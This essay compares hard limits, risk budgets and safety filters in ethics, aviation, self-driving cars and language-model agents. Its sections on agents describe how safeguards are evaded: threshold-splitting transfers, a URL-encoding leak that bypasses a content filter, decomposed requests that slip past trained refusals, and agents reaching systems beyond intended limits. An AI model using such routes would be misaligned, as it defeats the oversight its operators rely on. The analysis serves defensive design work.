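Repeated risk adds up under hard limits too. If a filter's sensor has a constant chance of failing in any hour, it will almost certainly fail if it runs for long enough. The filter's guarantee also lapses whenever a gust of wind exceeds the maximum the designer assumed. The main objection to hard limits is that in many systems nobody can guarantee that the limit will never be crossed, so somebody has to decide how much risk to tolerate.

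Oh and colleagues respond that a hard limit should hold within an *operational design domain*, the set of conditions a system is meant to handle. Engineers can then say exactly when the guarantee applies, which makes it easier for others to check. But choosing a domain also means accepting some risk. If gust strengths follow a bell curve and the engineers assume a maximum of four standard deviations above the average, about one gust in 30,000 will be stronger. A car that meets 10,000 independent gusts a year has a 27% chance of meeting at least one that exceeds the assumed maximum. Most such gusts would do no harm, because the car is rarely at the edge of the safe set, but the guarantee does not cover them.

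Moral philosophers know a similar difficulty with absolutist theories, which forbid certain kinds of act whatever the consequences. Suppose it is always wrong to break a promise, and an act has a probability p of breaking one. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, considers three rules that an absolutist might adopt:

- The act is forbidden whenever p is above zero. Since almost anything one does might break some forgotten promise, this forbids nearly everything.
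- The act is absolutely forbidden only when p is one. People are almost never completely certain, so the prohibition hardly ever applies.
- The act is absolutely forbidden when p is above some limit between zero and one. Below the limit, good enough consequences can justify it.

The third rule looks the most sensible and is close to what engineers do, but it does not follow from assigning a loss to the violation. If the loss is a finite number L, the expected loss is pL, and a large enough gain outweighs it at any probability p. If L is infinite, pL is infinite for every p above zero, which gives the first rule. Somebody therefore has to set the limit on risk as a separate decision and defend it.

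### The two skiers

Smith and Jackson's *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006) raised a problem for absolute prohibitions. Tarsney's *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists* restates it as follows. Two skiers are going down a mountain on separate paths. Each is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and you can stop a skier only by shooting him. Your moral theory requires you to kill a deliberate attacker in defence of others, but absolutely forbids killing somebody who does not know what he is doing. You are not sure which kind of person each skier is.

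Suppose that the theory tolerates a risk of up to 5%, and that each skier, independently of the other, has a 4% chance of being innocent. Shooting the first skier is acceptable, and so is shooting the second. But if you shoot both, the chance of killing at least one innocent person is

1 − 0.96² = 7.84%

That is above the limit, so the theory permits each shot on its own but forbids taking both. With 17 such skiers, the chance that at least one is innocent is slightly over 50%.

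Huemer applies the same reasoning to criminal courts. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe held that it is always wrong to punish a person known to be innocent. Courts that demanded absolute certainty would never convict anybody, and courts that accept less will eventually punish an innocent person. If 1% of convictions were mistaken, a court system that convicted 1,000 people would make ten mistakes on average and almost certainly at least one. Its designers would know this in advance, even though each verdict met the standard of proof. A safety filter makes many thousands of decisions, so even if the risk of each one is limited, the risk that the system makes at least one mistake can still be high.

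### Three replies

Tarsney replies that the limit applies to each choice separately, and that a pair of choices has no risk level of its own to evaluate. He thinks this fits absolutism, which does not allow trade-offs between violations. Absolutism forbids a person from telling a lie now even if it would keep them from telling five equally bad lies later.

Tarsney acknowledges a drawback of this reply. Suppose you could hit both skiers with one bullet. If you could also shoot them separately, he counts this as two choices, and it is permitted. If you could not, it is a single choice with a risk of 7.84%, and it is forbidden. The verdict therefore depends on whether you had the option of shooting them separately, even though you would not have used it and the victims and the risk are the same in both cases.

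Tarsney then considers 1,000 separate acts, each of which saves ten people and has a 1% chance of killing an innocent person. The chance that at least one innocent person dies is about 99.996%. An absolutist who permits one such act but not all 1,000 has to give everyone a lifetime "moral risk budget". One person could then be forbidden to do what another may do because the first had already taken more risks. He finds this implausible.

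Other defenders of a limit apply it separately to each person who bears the risk. Each skier has a 4% chance of being shot while innocent, whatever happens to the other, so neither can complain of a greater risk. This works where a harm falls on particular people, but it is less helpful for a forbidden region that describes a whole population, such as a collapse in the diversity of what people read.

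Engineers usually accept the risk budget that Tarsney finds implausible in ethics. They set a limit for a whole aircraft over a period of operation and divide it among the parts. If two shots together may carry a risk of at most 5%, each may carry at most 2.53%. It seems normal to remove a turbine disc from an engine after a set number of flights and leave a newer one in, although both would do the same work on the next flight. But somebody has to decide which acts count against the budget and keep a running total. In a system meant to run forever, any constant allowance per step eventually uses up the budget, so the allowance has to shrink quickly enough, as in the halving series.

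None of these replies determines how high the limit should be. Tarsney derives a minimum standard from *stochastic dominance*, a principle that rules out an option if another is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some level. In his example, you might have promised to help a friend paint her house this afternoon, but you also have tickets for a game. The game is worth 20 to you and painting is worth 5. An absolutist ranks keeping a promise above both and breaking one below both.

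Let p be the probability that you made the promise. Painting is always worth at least 5, and with probability p it is worth more than any game. The game reaches 20 only if you made no promise, which has probability 1 − p. Painting therefore dominates when p ≥ 1 − p, or p ≥ 50%. If your team also has a one-in-three chance of losing, and a loss would make the game worse than painting, the game reaches 20 with probability ⅔(1 − p), and painting dominates when p ≥ 40%.

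Tarsney concedes that 50% is far too lax for a judge who might punish an innocent person, and he allows for stricter principles. Dominance does not explain why a limit should be 5% or one in a billion. People have to choose such numbers by comparing the harm a failure would do with what preventing it would require.

### Limits that pilots can and cannot override

Aircraft makers differ on how firm a limit should be. In modern airliners, computers sit between the pilot's controls and the moving surfaces on the wings and tail, and can prevent the pilot from banking too steeply or raising the nose so far that the aircraft stalls. A stall happens when the *angle of attack*, the angle at which the air meets the wing, becomes too large and the wing loses much of its lift.

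In normal operation, the flight computers on Airbus aircraft such as the A330 prevent the pilot from exceeding certain limits. Pulling the stick all the way back produces the strongest climb that the limits allow. After certain failures, the computers switch to modes with fewer protections. On Boeing's 777, the controls become heavier as the aircraft approaches a limit, but a pilot who pulls hard enough can go past it.

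Boeing's extra force is a penalty that discourages the pilot from exceeding the limit, but a pilot with a good enough reason can still do it. A pilot about to hit a mountain might prefer to risk damaging the wings. The Airbus design makes the limit a hard constraint, so in an emergency the pilot can pull back fully at once without judging how much is too much. Boeing's design relies on the pilot's judgement as the last safeguard, whereas the Airbus design guards against possible errors in that judgement. Which design is safer depends on whether the pilot or the computer is more likely to be wrong when they disagree.

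On 7 October 2008, Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330, was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet. Three units supplied its computers with measurements such as airspeed and angle of attack. *In-flight upset* (2011), the final report of the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), traces the accident to one of these units, which began sending brief false values, or spikes, for all its measurements. Two minutes later, the flight control computers responded to spikes in the angle of attack by pushing the nose down. An earlier ATSB notice (2009) records two such dives that the pilots had not commanded. The accident injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers, and the crew made an emergency landing at Learmonth in Western Australia.

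Lowering the nose is the correct response when a wing is about to stall, but this aircraft was in normal cruise and its wing was not about to stall. A filter can use only the measured state, while the proof that it keeps the system safe applies to the true state. If a sensor's error never exceeds one degree, engineers can allow for it by moving the boundary one degree inwards. No such margin covers a spike, because a spike can be any size.

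The usual protection against a false reading is to compare several sensors. If three units report 2, 2 and 50 degrees, a computer that takes the middle value ignores the spike. The A330 had three units, but a "design limitation" in its software meant that several spikes from one unit could cause a dive in "a very rare and specific situation", according to the final report, as quoted in the encyclopaedia article *Qantas Flight 72*.

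If the pilots could have overridden the limit, they could have resisted the dive, but only after noticing it and reacting, and people who are not wearing seat belts can be hurt within a second or so. A single accident also cannot show which design is safer, because the same protection has prevented stalls on other flights. Switching the protection off when a part fails, as on the F-16, helps only if the system detects the failure, and the computers on Flight 72 acted on the false values as if they were real.

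## Does the method work for language-model agents?

A language-model agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task by calling *tools*, such as functions that send an email, search a database or make a payment. The model writes a request, ordinary software carries it out, and the model reads the result before writing the next request. A safety filter can check each request before the software carries it out. The filter works with any main controller, including a language model whose requests nobody can predict. Engineers still have to predict what each request will change, which requires a state.

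The full state would include the text the model has read, the files it has changed, the messages other people have received and the balances of several accounts. Nobody has equations for most of this, but a particular rule may require tracking only one or two numbers.

### Six payments of 900

Suppose a company lets an agent pay suppliers. No single payment may exceed 1,000, and all payments together may not exceed 5,000. The agent makes six payments of 900. A filter that checks each payment separately lets all six through, even though their total of 5,400 exceeds the overall limit.

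The sixth payment is identical to the first, so no inspection of that payment alone can show what is wrong with it. The filter has to remember the total paid so far, s. When the agent requests a payment a, the filter lets it through only if

a ≤ 1,000 and s + a ≤ 5,000

After five payments s is 4,500, so the filter refuses another 900 but would allow 500. Including s in the state turns the rule about a sequence of payments back into a rule about the state. The allowed set contains every s up to 5,000, and the fallback is to refuse the payment. Refusing leaves s unchanged, so every allowed state is also safe. The agent can therefore spend right up to the limit, without a margin equivalent to a braking distance.

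Many other rules work the same way. The rule "never email anyone outside the company after opening a confidential file" needs one extra bit to record whether the agent has opened such a file. A rule that payments total no more than 5,000 in any 24 hours needs the times and amounts of the last day's payments. In principle, designers could put the agent's whole history into the state, and any rule that forbids certain sequences of actions would then forbid certain states. In practice, they need a summary short enough for software to maintain correctly.

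The total also has to cover everyone who can spend the money. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) sets out a framework for assistants that act without being asked. It defines the permitted actions by a test that can read the agent's memory, so the test can use a running total. When one agent delegates to another, everything the second may do must lie within what the first has granted. But this condition applies to each delegation separately, so an agent with 5,000 to spend could grant the full 5,000 to each of two sub-agents, and they could spend 10,000 between them without either exceeding its grant. To prevent this, the sub-agents have to share one total. The formal part of the framework consists of definitions, and the work reports no experiments, so it shows where such a total belongs but not whether real agents can maintain it.

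### What single-action checks cannot detect

*From Admission to Invariants* (Fernandez, 2026) turns the problem with the six payments into a theorem. A company that authorises an agent has a pattern of behaviour in mind, for instance that the agent will mostly read data and only occasionally send any. Fernandez calls the whole sequences of actions that fit this pattern the "admissible behavior space". An enforcement check reports either a violation or no violation. The main assumption is that the check compares individual actions with fixed rules and ignores the sequence as a whole. The theorem is that the check's reports then cannot show whether the agent's behaviour is still admissible.

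For example, five payments of 900 are within the total limit and six are not, but both produce the report "no violation". Any calculation that uses only this report must therefore give the same answer in both cases.

As stated, the theorem requires only that some sequences be admissible and others not, which is too weak. If the admissible sequences are exactly those without a forbidden action, checking each action on its own identifies them perfectly. The proof also needs a requirement on the whole sequence that goes beyond the rules for single actions. Fernandez writes that every practical enforcement mechanism known to the author satisfies the main assumption, but a bank card with a daily spending limit does not, and neither does the filter that remembers s. The theorem is therefore a good argument against checks without memory, but it doesn't limit enforcement in general.

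Fernandez proposes measuring the drift instead. The *Invariant Measurement Layer* records the agent's first 50 actions and scores how far its later behaviour departs from them. The score combines the change in the mix of tools, the average riskiness of the tools used and the length of the delegation chains. The record stays fixed because a baseline drawn from the agent's recent behaviour would shift along with a slow change, making the change harder to detect.

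In three 300-step simulations, the behaviour began to change at step 50. In one, the probability of choosing a low-risk tool fell from 75% to 15%. The score passed its alarm threshold of 0.20 at steps 256, 130 and 258. The enforcement check reported no violations, but it could not have reported any, because the two forbidden tools were not among the six that the simulated agent could use, and the delegation chains reached a length of five when the limit was ten. Fernandez designed the simulations this way to illustrate the theorem, so the absence of violations does not show how real agents behave.

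The alarms are weak evidence too. In the simulation with the changing tools, the alarm came more than 200 steps after the change began. The score was already 0.15 for the first 50 actions, before anything had changed, and 0.22 for the last 50. The threshold of 0.20 is close to both scores, and Fernandez gives no rate of false alarms. On a live automation platform, the alarm came after nine steps, with a threshold of 0.30. In another experiment, which used LangGraph, a standard toolkit for building agents, the alarm came after 126 steps on average over six runs. That agent picked tools according to preset probabilities instead of using a language model, so the experiment doesn't show how the score would behave with a real one.

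### A viability index

*Governing What You Cannot Observe* (Marín and Chaudhary, 2026) applies Aubin's viability theory directly to agents. The state in its system, RiskGate, consists of statistics about recent behaviour that measure how far the agent's transactions and tool calls have moved from their usual pattern, how differently it treats groups of people, and how stable RiskGate's own settings are. The three constraints, on drift, fairness and stability, each have a margin that is at most 1 and turns negative when the constraint is broken. The paper calls the set of states that satisfy all three the viability space. This is the allowed set, not the largest safe set, because its definition does not concern the future.

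They combine the three margins, d₁ for drift, d₂ for fairness and d₃ for stability, into a *viability index*:

VI = 0.5 d₁ + 0.3 d₂ + 0.2 d₃

RiskGate raises any margin below −1 to −1 before averaging the margins into its index. Good margins can hide a bad one in this average. In a worked example, an agent screens 500 loan applications and gradually blocks more people from a minority group. By the end, it would block 38% of them and 12% of everyone else, a gap of 26 percentage points, when the limit is 25. The fairness margin is then −0.04, but the index is still 0.634 because the other two margins are high. Hamilton-Jacobi methods avoid this problem by using the smallest margin instead of an average. RiskGate also classifies a state by its worst constraint, so it would count this state as a violation regardless of the index.

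The forecast has the same weakness. RiskGate fits a straight line to the last 50 values of the index and calculates when the line will reach zero. After 300 applications, it predicts that this will take another 1,219, but the fairness limit would be broken after another 181. Marín and Chaudhary call the forecast conservative, but it overestimates the time left, which is the more dangerous error. They acknowledge that a separate forecast for each constraint would solve the problem. In the example, RiskGate acts at application 300 because of a separate target for the gap between the groups, not because of the forecast.

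The other example resembles the six payments. An attacker makes an agent attempt five transfers of $4,800 to the same destination, each just below the $5,000 at which a second person must approve. The index stays near 0.91 throughout. A separate component looks for three or more transfers to one destination that are each below the threshold but together reach it. It blocks the fifth transfer, after $19,200 has gone, although the pattern was complete at the third. The component has memory, as Fernandez's theorem requires, but that memory helps only if it tracks the pattern the attack uses. Five transfers to five different accounts, for example, would match none of the four patterns listed.

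Marín and Chaudhary calculate all of these numbers from assumed values and leave measurement in a running agent to later work. They also compare RiskGate with eleven failures that other researchers had documented in live agents. By their own rating, RiskGate covers two of the failures well, eight partly and one poorly.

### Stopping as a fallback

Marín and Chaudhary add every state in which the emergency stop has been pressed to the viability space. In their one theorem about staying viable, they prove that a system starting anywhere in this enlarged space can remain in it forever. This follows almost at once, because the stop is always available and a stopped system counts as viable, and they call the result "deliberately weak". To show that the agent can keep working within its constraints, they would have to prove that tightening its limits takes effect faster than its behaviour drifts,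 which they only assume.

The payment filter does better because it refuses only the payment that would break the limit and lets the agent carry on with everything else. Ferreira's framework likewise lets the agent wait, defer or do nothing at every step. This is an advantage over vehicles, which have no neutral action that is always safe. If a car is heading for a wall and the driver does nothing, it will crash even if it could still have stopped in time. The lack of an always-safe action is why a car's safe set takes so much work to compute.

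Doing nothing is safe for an agent only if the state stays the same when the agent stops acting. Suppose an agent with a spending limit of 5,000 sets up a standing order of 900 a month. The first payment is well within the limit, but the total reaches 5,400 in the sixth month, even if somebody switches the agent off in the second. Once the order exists, refusing further requests will not keep the total within the limit, and somebody has to cancel the order. To keep refusal as a safe fallback, the filter must count money the agent has promised as well as money it has paid, and reject any standing order that could take the total past 5,000.

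Tasks that are dangerous to interrupt cause the same difficulty. If an agent replacing a hospital's appointment system has shut down the old system, stopping before the new one works leaves the hospital without a working one. The filter has to act earlier, as it does for a car. It could block the agent from shutting down the old system until the new one has passed its tests.

### One gate for every action

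A filter on the payment tool controls only payments made through that tool. *The Two Boundaries* (McCann, 2026) describes an agent that can send emails, query a database and browse the web. A content filter checks its emails for sensitive information. The agent retrieves the information from the database, encodes it in a web address and opens the address in the browser, which has no filter. McCann attributes such failures to a mismatch between what a system can do and what its safeguards cover.

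McCann's argument starts from Rice's theorem of 1953, which proves that no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. McCann concludes that no tool can determine in general whether an agent's program will comply with a policy. This is correct for tools that analyse a program in advance. A safety filter has an easier task because it only has to decide about each specific action when the program requests it. So the theorem rules out certifying arbitrary agents from their code, but not supervising them while they run.

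McCann's solution is supervision of this kind. The agent's code can run any computation, but it can affect the outside world only by issuing requests in a fixed format. A single gate checks every request and either carries it out or refuses it. Operating systems handle a program's request to read a file in a similar way. If the agent has no other route to the outside world, the gate covers every effect the agent can have on it.

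A gate that covers every action can still make wrong decisions. In the web address example, the browser request would now pass through the gate, but if the gate checks only whether the agent may browse, it will approve the request and the information will leak. To stop the leak, the gate would have to recognise the encoded information, which means judging content, and the fixed format was meant to make that unnecessary. Similarly, a gate that checks only whether the agent may make payments of up to 1,000 will approve all six payments of 900. McCann acknowledges that a gate will faithfully enforce a bad policy.

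The evidence for the design is mostly mathematical. McCann cites 454 computer-checked theorems reported in a companion paper. They apply to a real agent only to the extent that it matches the formal description, and McCann notes that most existing agent frameworks would have to be rebuilt to fit it. The only measurement is of speed. Over 50 repetitions, an action took a median of 0.23 milliseconds with the gate and 0.24 without it. The gate therefore adds almost no delay, but the test did not include an agent trying to get around it.

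Several times in 2026, AI agents reached systems outside the limits their developers had intended. A guarantee about the payment tool does not cover an agent that finds a password and pays through the bank's website. The filter's recorded total would stay at 4,500 while the real total grew, and the filter would keep approving payments based on the wrong total, much as the computers on Flight 72 acted on false readings. The proof that s never exceeds 5,000 would still be valid, but only for the recorded total. Somebody has to make sure separately that the agent has no other way to pay, by withholding passwords and network access, and has to check again whenever the agent receives a new tool.

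### Rules the model is trained to follow

Developers can also train the model to refuse certain requests. McCann describes the difference between this training and a forbidden region as one between "unlikely" and "impossible". Training on human feedback makes some texts less probable, but the model can still produce any text. As with penalties, even a small probability of failure per request makes a failure likely over enough requests.

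Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, sets out how the company wants its language model to behave. Most of it asks Claude to weigh considerations against one another, but it also contains a short list of hard constraints, such as never helping anybody build weapons capable of mass casualties. Claude is supposed to treat these constraints as boundaries on what it may do, and not weigh them against the benefits of an action. The constitution points out that Claude can always comply with all of them at once, because refusing never violates any.

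Claude can always satisfy all of its hard constraints by refusing to act, because Anthropic wrote them only as prohibitions on what Claude itself does. They do not require Claude to prevent other people from doing the same things. If Claude also had an absolute duty to stop every attack it learned about, refusing to act could break that duty, and in some situations no action might satisfy every rule. The drawback, as with the parked car, is that a model that refused everything would satisfy the hard constraints but be of no use to anyone.

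The constitution therefore describes a forbidden region in the strict sense, but training alone cannot enforce it that strictly. Claude has to recognise that a request falls under a constraint and then refuse. Either step can fail, for example when somebody disguises the request or splits it into harmless-looking parts. Splitting a request poses the same problem as the six payments, except that there is no number like s to measure how close the answers have come to a weapon.

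External enforcement cannot simply replace training for language-model agents. A few lines of code can decide whether s + a exceeds 5,000, but not whether an explanation of a chemical process would help a poisoner or a student. Developers can use a second model to judge the first model's answers, and a person who deceives one may not deceive the other. But the second model also blocks some harmless answers and allows some harmful ones, so it lowers the probability of failure but does not prove that the system is safe. Filters suit limits on spending, file access and network connections because software can compute these exactly. Constraints on what a text means still depend on a model's judgement.

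Learning also affects the two kinds of rule differently. Ferreira's framework excludes hard constraints from ordinary learning and allows them to change only with explicit approval. Software that keeps a running total outside the model can meet this requirement, since retraining the model does not change the software. A trained constraint is stored in the same weights as everything else the model has learned, so further training for an unrelated purpose may unintentionally weaken it. Developers therefore have to retest the constraint after each update, and the tests can cover only a small sample of the requests people might make.

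## Is staying out of a forbidden region the same as being responsible?

A self-driving car that is hit from behind while waiting at a red light has been in a collision without doing anything wrong. People therefore judge whether a car drove responsibly separately from whether it crashed. Basir's definition of responsibility cannot capture this distinction because it depends only on which states a system can reach.

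### The six layers

The Social Responsibility Stack, which Basir introduced in 2025, divides the work of keeping an AI system within social limits into six layers.

| Layer | What people do there |
|---|---|
| 1. Value grounding | turn values such as fairness into measurable limits |
| 2. Socio-technical impact modelling | work out how the system will change the people and institutions around it, and how they will change the system |
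| 3. Design-time safeguards | build the limits into the model, its data and its interface |
| 4. Behavioural feedback interfaces | show users how certain the system is, and watch for too much reliance on it |
| 5. Continuous social auditing | measure the system in use and correct it when it breaks a limit |
| 6. Governance and stakeholder inclusion | decide who may set limits, order changes and hear appeals |

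One of Basir's examples is software that helps an emergency department decide which patients to see first. In the first layer, the hospital turns fairness into a limit on how much the share of urgent cases the software misses may differ between any two groups of patients. In the third, designers make the software pass uncertain cases to a person. If audits in the fifth layer find that the gap between groups is growing, a governance board in the sixth can order a return to an earlier version.

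Four signals define the allowed set. The limits below come from a scorecard that Basir offers as an illustration.

- *Fairness drift* is the difference between the system's current predictions for a group and its predictions at the start. On a scale where zero means no change, it may be at most 0.05.
- *Autonomy preservation* is the share of decisions that people meaningfully review or can still override or contest. It must be at least 0.80.
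- *Cognitive burden* combines the effort users spend on switching tasks and on explanations with their answers to a standard workload questionnaire. It may not rise above its starting level.
- *Explanation clarity* is the average score of users on a test of whether they understood the system's explanations. It must be at least 4 out of 5.

These signals can miss the problems they are meant to detect. Fairness drift measures only change, so a model that treats a group unfairly from the first day and never changes has zero drift. The autonomy score depends on what counts as meaningful. If an office makes 1,000 decisions and lets the software make 150 of them alone, its score is 0.85. But if staff approve 300 of the other 850 within seconds, without reading the file or leaving a way to contest the result, a strict auditor would put the score at 0.55.

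Basir's case studies describe how the stack would work in a hospital, among cooperating vehicles and in a benefits office. They report no results from a running system, and Basir leaves implementation and evaluation to future work.

### The definition and Theorem 1

In the January 2026 paper, Basir defines an execution of a system as responsible if and only if

Reach(N, M₀) ∩ M_bad = ∅

Here N is a model of the system (a Petri net, in which events move tokens between places), M₀ is its starting state, and M_bad is the set of forbidden states. The condition is that the system can't reach any forbidden state from its starting state.

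Theorem 1 then equates responsibility with the invariance of the allowed set. According to the proof sketch, if the system can reach a forbidden state, some finite sequence of permitted actions leads there, and otherwise no sequence does. This follows from the meaning of "reach". To show more, Basir would have to start from an independent account of responsibility, for example one based on what people owe each other, and prove that it agrees with the reachability condition.

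The theorem is also slightly wrong if taken literally. If a working filter always makes a car brake in time, the car can't reach a forbidden state, so its execution is responsible. The set of states the car can reach is invariant, but the allowed set is not, because it still includes states from which a crash is inevitable.

### The conflict between the two papers

The 2026 paper requires the state to remain in the allowed set at every moment and calls this a "hard execution-level requirement". In 2025, Basir described the stack as a way to monitor and intervene, and expressly did not claim that it guarantees invariance under all disturbances. The difference matters because of when the 2025 mechanism acts.

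For each signal, that mechanism calculates a margin similar to a barrier function. The margin for autonomy is b = A − 0.80, where A is the current score. Mitigation starts when a margin becomes negative, which means the system has already left the allowed set.

Suppose an office audits itself once a month and finds autonomy scores of 0.87, 0.84, 0.81 and 0.78. The office starts mitigation after the fourth audit. By then it has broken the 2026 requirement, and nothing it does later can change that. If hiring and training more reviewers takes three months and the decline continues meanwhile, the score falls to 0.69 before it recovers.

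A safety filter would act earlier. The score falls by 0.03 a month, up to a month can pass between audits, and the remedy takes three months. The office therefore has to start hiring while the score is still at least

0.80 + 4 × 0.03 = 0.92

This is the office's braking distance, and an office that starts at 0.87 is already too close to the limit. In some passages, Basir rightly starts mitigation when a signal "approaches" its limit, but he does not work out how large the margin should be, which depends on how fast each signal can fall and how quickly each remedy works.

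The other tools in the 2025 paper do not close the gap. One adds weighted penalties for breaking social limits to the model's training objective, which lets the model trade a violation for better performance. In 2026, Basir criticises this practice of treating responsibility as one more objective, yet describes the original stack as if it had always treated it as an invariant. Another tool moves the model's settings or outputs back into the allowed region when it detects a violation. This could work as a hard limit on the software's outputs, but it cannot stop staff from approving scores without reading the files.

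The 2025 paper might describe what an organisation can do in practice, while the 2026 paper describes an ideal to aim for. If so, an organisation could run the whole 2025 mechanism perfectly and still not meet the 2026 definition.

### A duty of care for cars

Engineers had already tried to define responsibility for machines that share the road with people. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), a paper from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, starts with a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway, with other cars in front, behind and on both sides. If one of them swerves towards it, the surrounded car has no room to avoid a collision. No design can rule this out except by keeping the car off the road.

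They therefore require something weaker, that the car never *cause* an accident. Their model, *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS), is based on the duty of care in the law of negligence, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. It formalises five rules:

1. Never run into the car ahead.
2. Leave enough room when moving in front of another car.
3. Do not insist on right of way when somebody fails to yield.
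4. Take extra care where something may be hidden from view.
5. Prevent any accident you can, unless doing so would cause a different one.

For the first rule, the model gives the distance that a following car must keep from the car in front:

d = v_r T + ½aT² + (v_r + aT)²/(2b_r) − v_f²/(2b_f)

or zero, if the result is negative. The speeds of the rear and front cars are v_r and v_f. The rear car needs T seconds to react and may still accelerate at up to a during that time. It then brakes with at least b_r, while the front car brakes with at most b_f. The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car needs to stop, and the last is the distance the front car covers while stopping.

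If both cars travel at 20 m/s, with T = 0.5 seconds, a = 2 m/s², b_r = 5 m/s² and b_f = 8 m/s², the rear car must stay about 29 metres back. It would need 54 metres if the front car could stop instantly. The choice of b_f therefore determines how sudden a stop the rear car has to prepare for. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose such values, because the values determine what drivers may reasonably expect of one another.

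When the gap becomes too small, each car has a *proper response*. The rear car has T seconds to react and must then brake with at least b_r until the gap is safe again, while the front car must not brake harder than b_f. If a collision follows, the car that failed to respond properly is responsible. *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark* (2018) formalizes this as a definition and a theorem that a car following the policy is never responsible for an accident. Like Basir's Theorem 1, the theorem follows almost directly from the definition. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also prove the more informative result that on a road where all lanes run in parallel, no cars collide if they all respond properly. So the model can't prevent every accident, but each one that happens can be traced to a car that broke a rule.

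The rules require a car to respond to other people's mistakes when it can. A driver with a green light who sees a car stuck in the junction must brake if there is enough room. But if a pedestrian steps out against a red light when the car is already too close to stop, the car is not responsible. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) interprets the model as requiring cars to avoid aggressive driving while permitting them to drive assertively, with society deciding where to draw the line between the two.

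### Criticism of the following distance

The main criticism is of the formula's fixed values. Suppose rain halves the braking of both cars, to 2.5 m/s² for the rear car and 4 m/s² for the front one. The safe distance rises to about 48 metres, so a car that still keeps 29 metres will hit the car in front if that car brakes as hard as it can. Under the model, the rear car would also be at fault for not braking at 5 m/s² or more, even though no driver could have braked that hard on that road and the real mistake was using dry-road values in the rain.

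*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) examines how much these values vary. Brakes overheat or get wet, tyres wear, and a car going downhill or round a bend has less grip left for stopping. The car in front may have unusually good brakes, and the rear car has no information about them. Preparing for the worst combination would mean driving on a dry, flat road as if it were an icy hill, and few people would want such a car. The criticism is more credible because one of the paper's authors worked at Intel, which was using the model in its own test vehicles with Mobileye.

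They also found crashes that the formula does not prevent. It compares only the positions where the two vehicles stop, but they can collide before then. Suppose a car at 30 m/s comes up behind a lorry at 20 m/s. The lorry brakes at 3 m/s², and the car holds its speed for half a second before braking at 8 m/s². The formula gives a minimum gap of less than 5 metres, because the car stops so quickly. But the car gains over 5 metres on the lorry before it starts to brake, and another 13 before it has slowed to the lorry's speed, so it needs more than 18 metres. The original proof assumed that the rear car had the weaker brakes, so it did not cover this case.

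Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues allow different values for rain, ice and snow, but the car then has to identify which conditions it is in. Koopman and colleagues propose dividing the conditions into many small domains and proving safety in each. The remaining uncertainty is then whether the car has identified the right domain. Fraunhofer's *The Story of Resilience, Part 4* (2023) compares the fixed rules to the light barriers that stop factory machines when somebody reaches in. It argues that a car's limits should adapt to its surroundings, but that human engineers should keep deciding how much risk is acceptable. *VLM-CASE* (2026) repeats the criticism that values fixed at the design stage are either unsafe or too cautious.

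*Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) raises a different objection, that the model can assign responsibility wrongly when a car departs from its proper response and other road users benefit. For instance, a driver might brake less than the rule requires so that a lorry skidding up from behind has room. The paper proposes measuring causal responsibility by how far one road user's movement reduces the actions open to another. Calculating this means considering every possible action of everybody present, which currently takes too long for use on the road.

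### Sharing the effort of avoidance

Other researchers treat responsibility as a share of the work of avoiding a collision. *Learning responsibility allocations for multi-agent interactions* (2024) examines how much each driver contributes to keeping everybody safe. Remy, Chang and Leung (2026) address this question in *Learning Probabilistic Responsibility Allocations for Multi-Agent Interactions* with a safety filter that covers several drivers at once. Each driver has a desired action, and the filter looks for the smallest changes to these actions that together satisfy the barrier condition. A weight for each driver determines how heavily the filter penalizes changes to that driver's action.

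Suppose two cars are driving towards each other on a narrow road. Both drivers would like to keep their speed, but the barrier condition requires their braking to add up to at least 3 m/s². With weights w₁ and w₂, and leaving out some smaller terms, the filter solves

minimise w₁u₁² + w₂u₂², subject to u₁ + u₂ ≥ 3

where u₁ and u₂ are the two amounts of braking. If w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 2, the first car brakes at 2 m/s² and the second at 1 m/s². The first driver has done two-thirds of the work and is, in this sense, the more responsible one. A larger weight therefore means less responsibility. An earlier version, *Learning Responsibility Allocations for Safe Human-Robot Interaction with Applications to Autonomous Driving* (2023), used the opposite convention, with positive numbers for drivers who do more than an even share.

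Nobody can observe the weights directly, so Remy and colleagues infer them from recordings of real traffic, choosing the weights that make the filter's output best match what the drivers did. The inferred weights depend on what the model assumes each driver wanted. If the first driver was going to stop at a shop anyway, she gave up nothing for the other driver, but a model that assumes she wanted to keep her speed attributes two-thirds of the effort to her.

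The weights describe how people behave, not how they ought to. If the second driver had refused to slow down at all, the first would have had to do all the braking. Under the model, the second driver would then be less responsible, meaning that he contributed less, while most people would call him irresponsible and blame him for the danger. To judge blame from the weights, one also has to know how much each driver *should* have contributed, which a rule about right of way can settle.

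Even so, the approach includes a way to divide responsibility, which Basir's definition lacks. A benefits office can drift into blind reliance on a risk score because the supplier oversold it, managers rewarded speed and staff stopped checking. Basir's condition applies only to the arrangement as a whole, so it doesn't separate the responsibility of the supplier, the managers and the staff.

### Answerability, control and knowledge

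In *What's my role?*, Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2024) distinguish four senses of responsibility for an event. If a benefits office wrongly refuses a claim because of a faulty score, the fault in the software is a *causal* factor. A supervisor may have *role* responsibility because checking refusals is part of the job. The agency may be *legally* responsible and have to pay compensation. Whether anybody is *morally* responsible is a further question. Ryan and colleagues model who has which tasks and resources, partly to keep operators and developers from taking a disproportionate share of the blame.

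Many philosophers connect moral responsibility with *answerability*. A person is answerable for something if it makes sense to ask them to justify it. It makes sense to ask a manager why the office cut its reviews, but not to ask a storm why it flooded the building. Two conditions that go back to Aristotle also apply: the person must have had enough control over what happened, and must either have known what they were doing or been at fault for not knowing.

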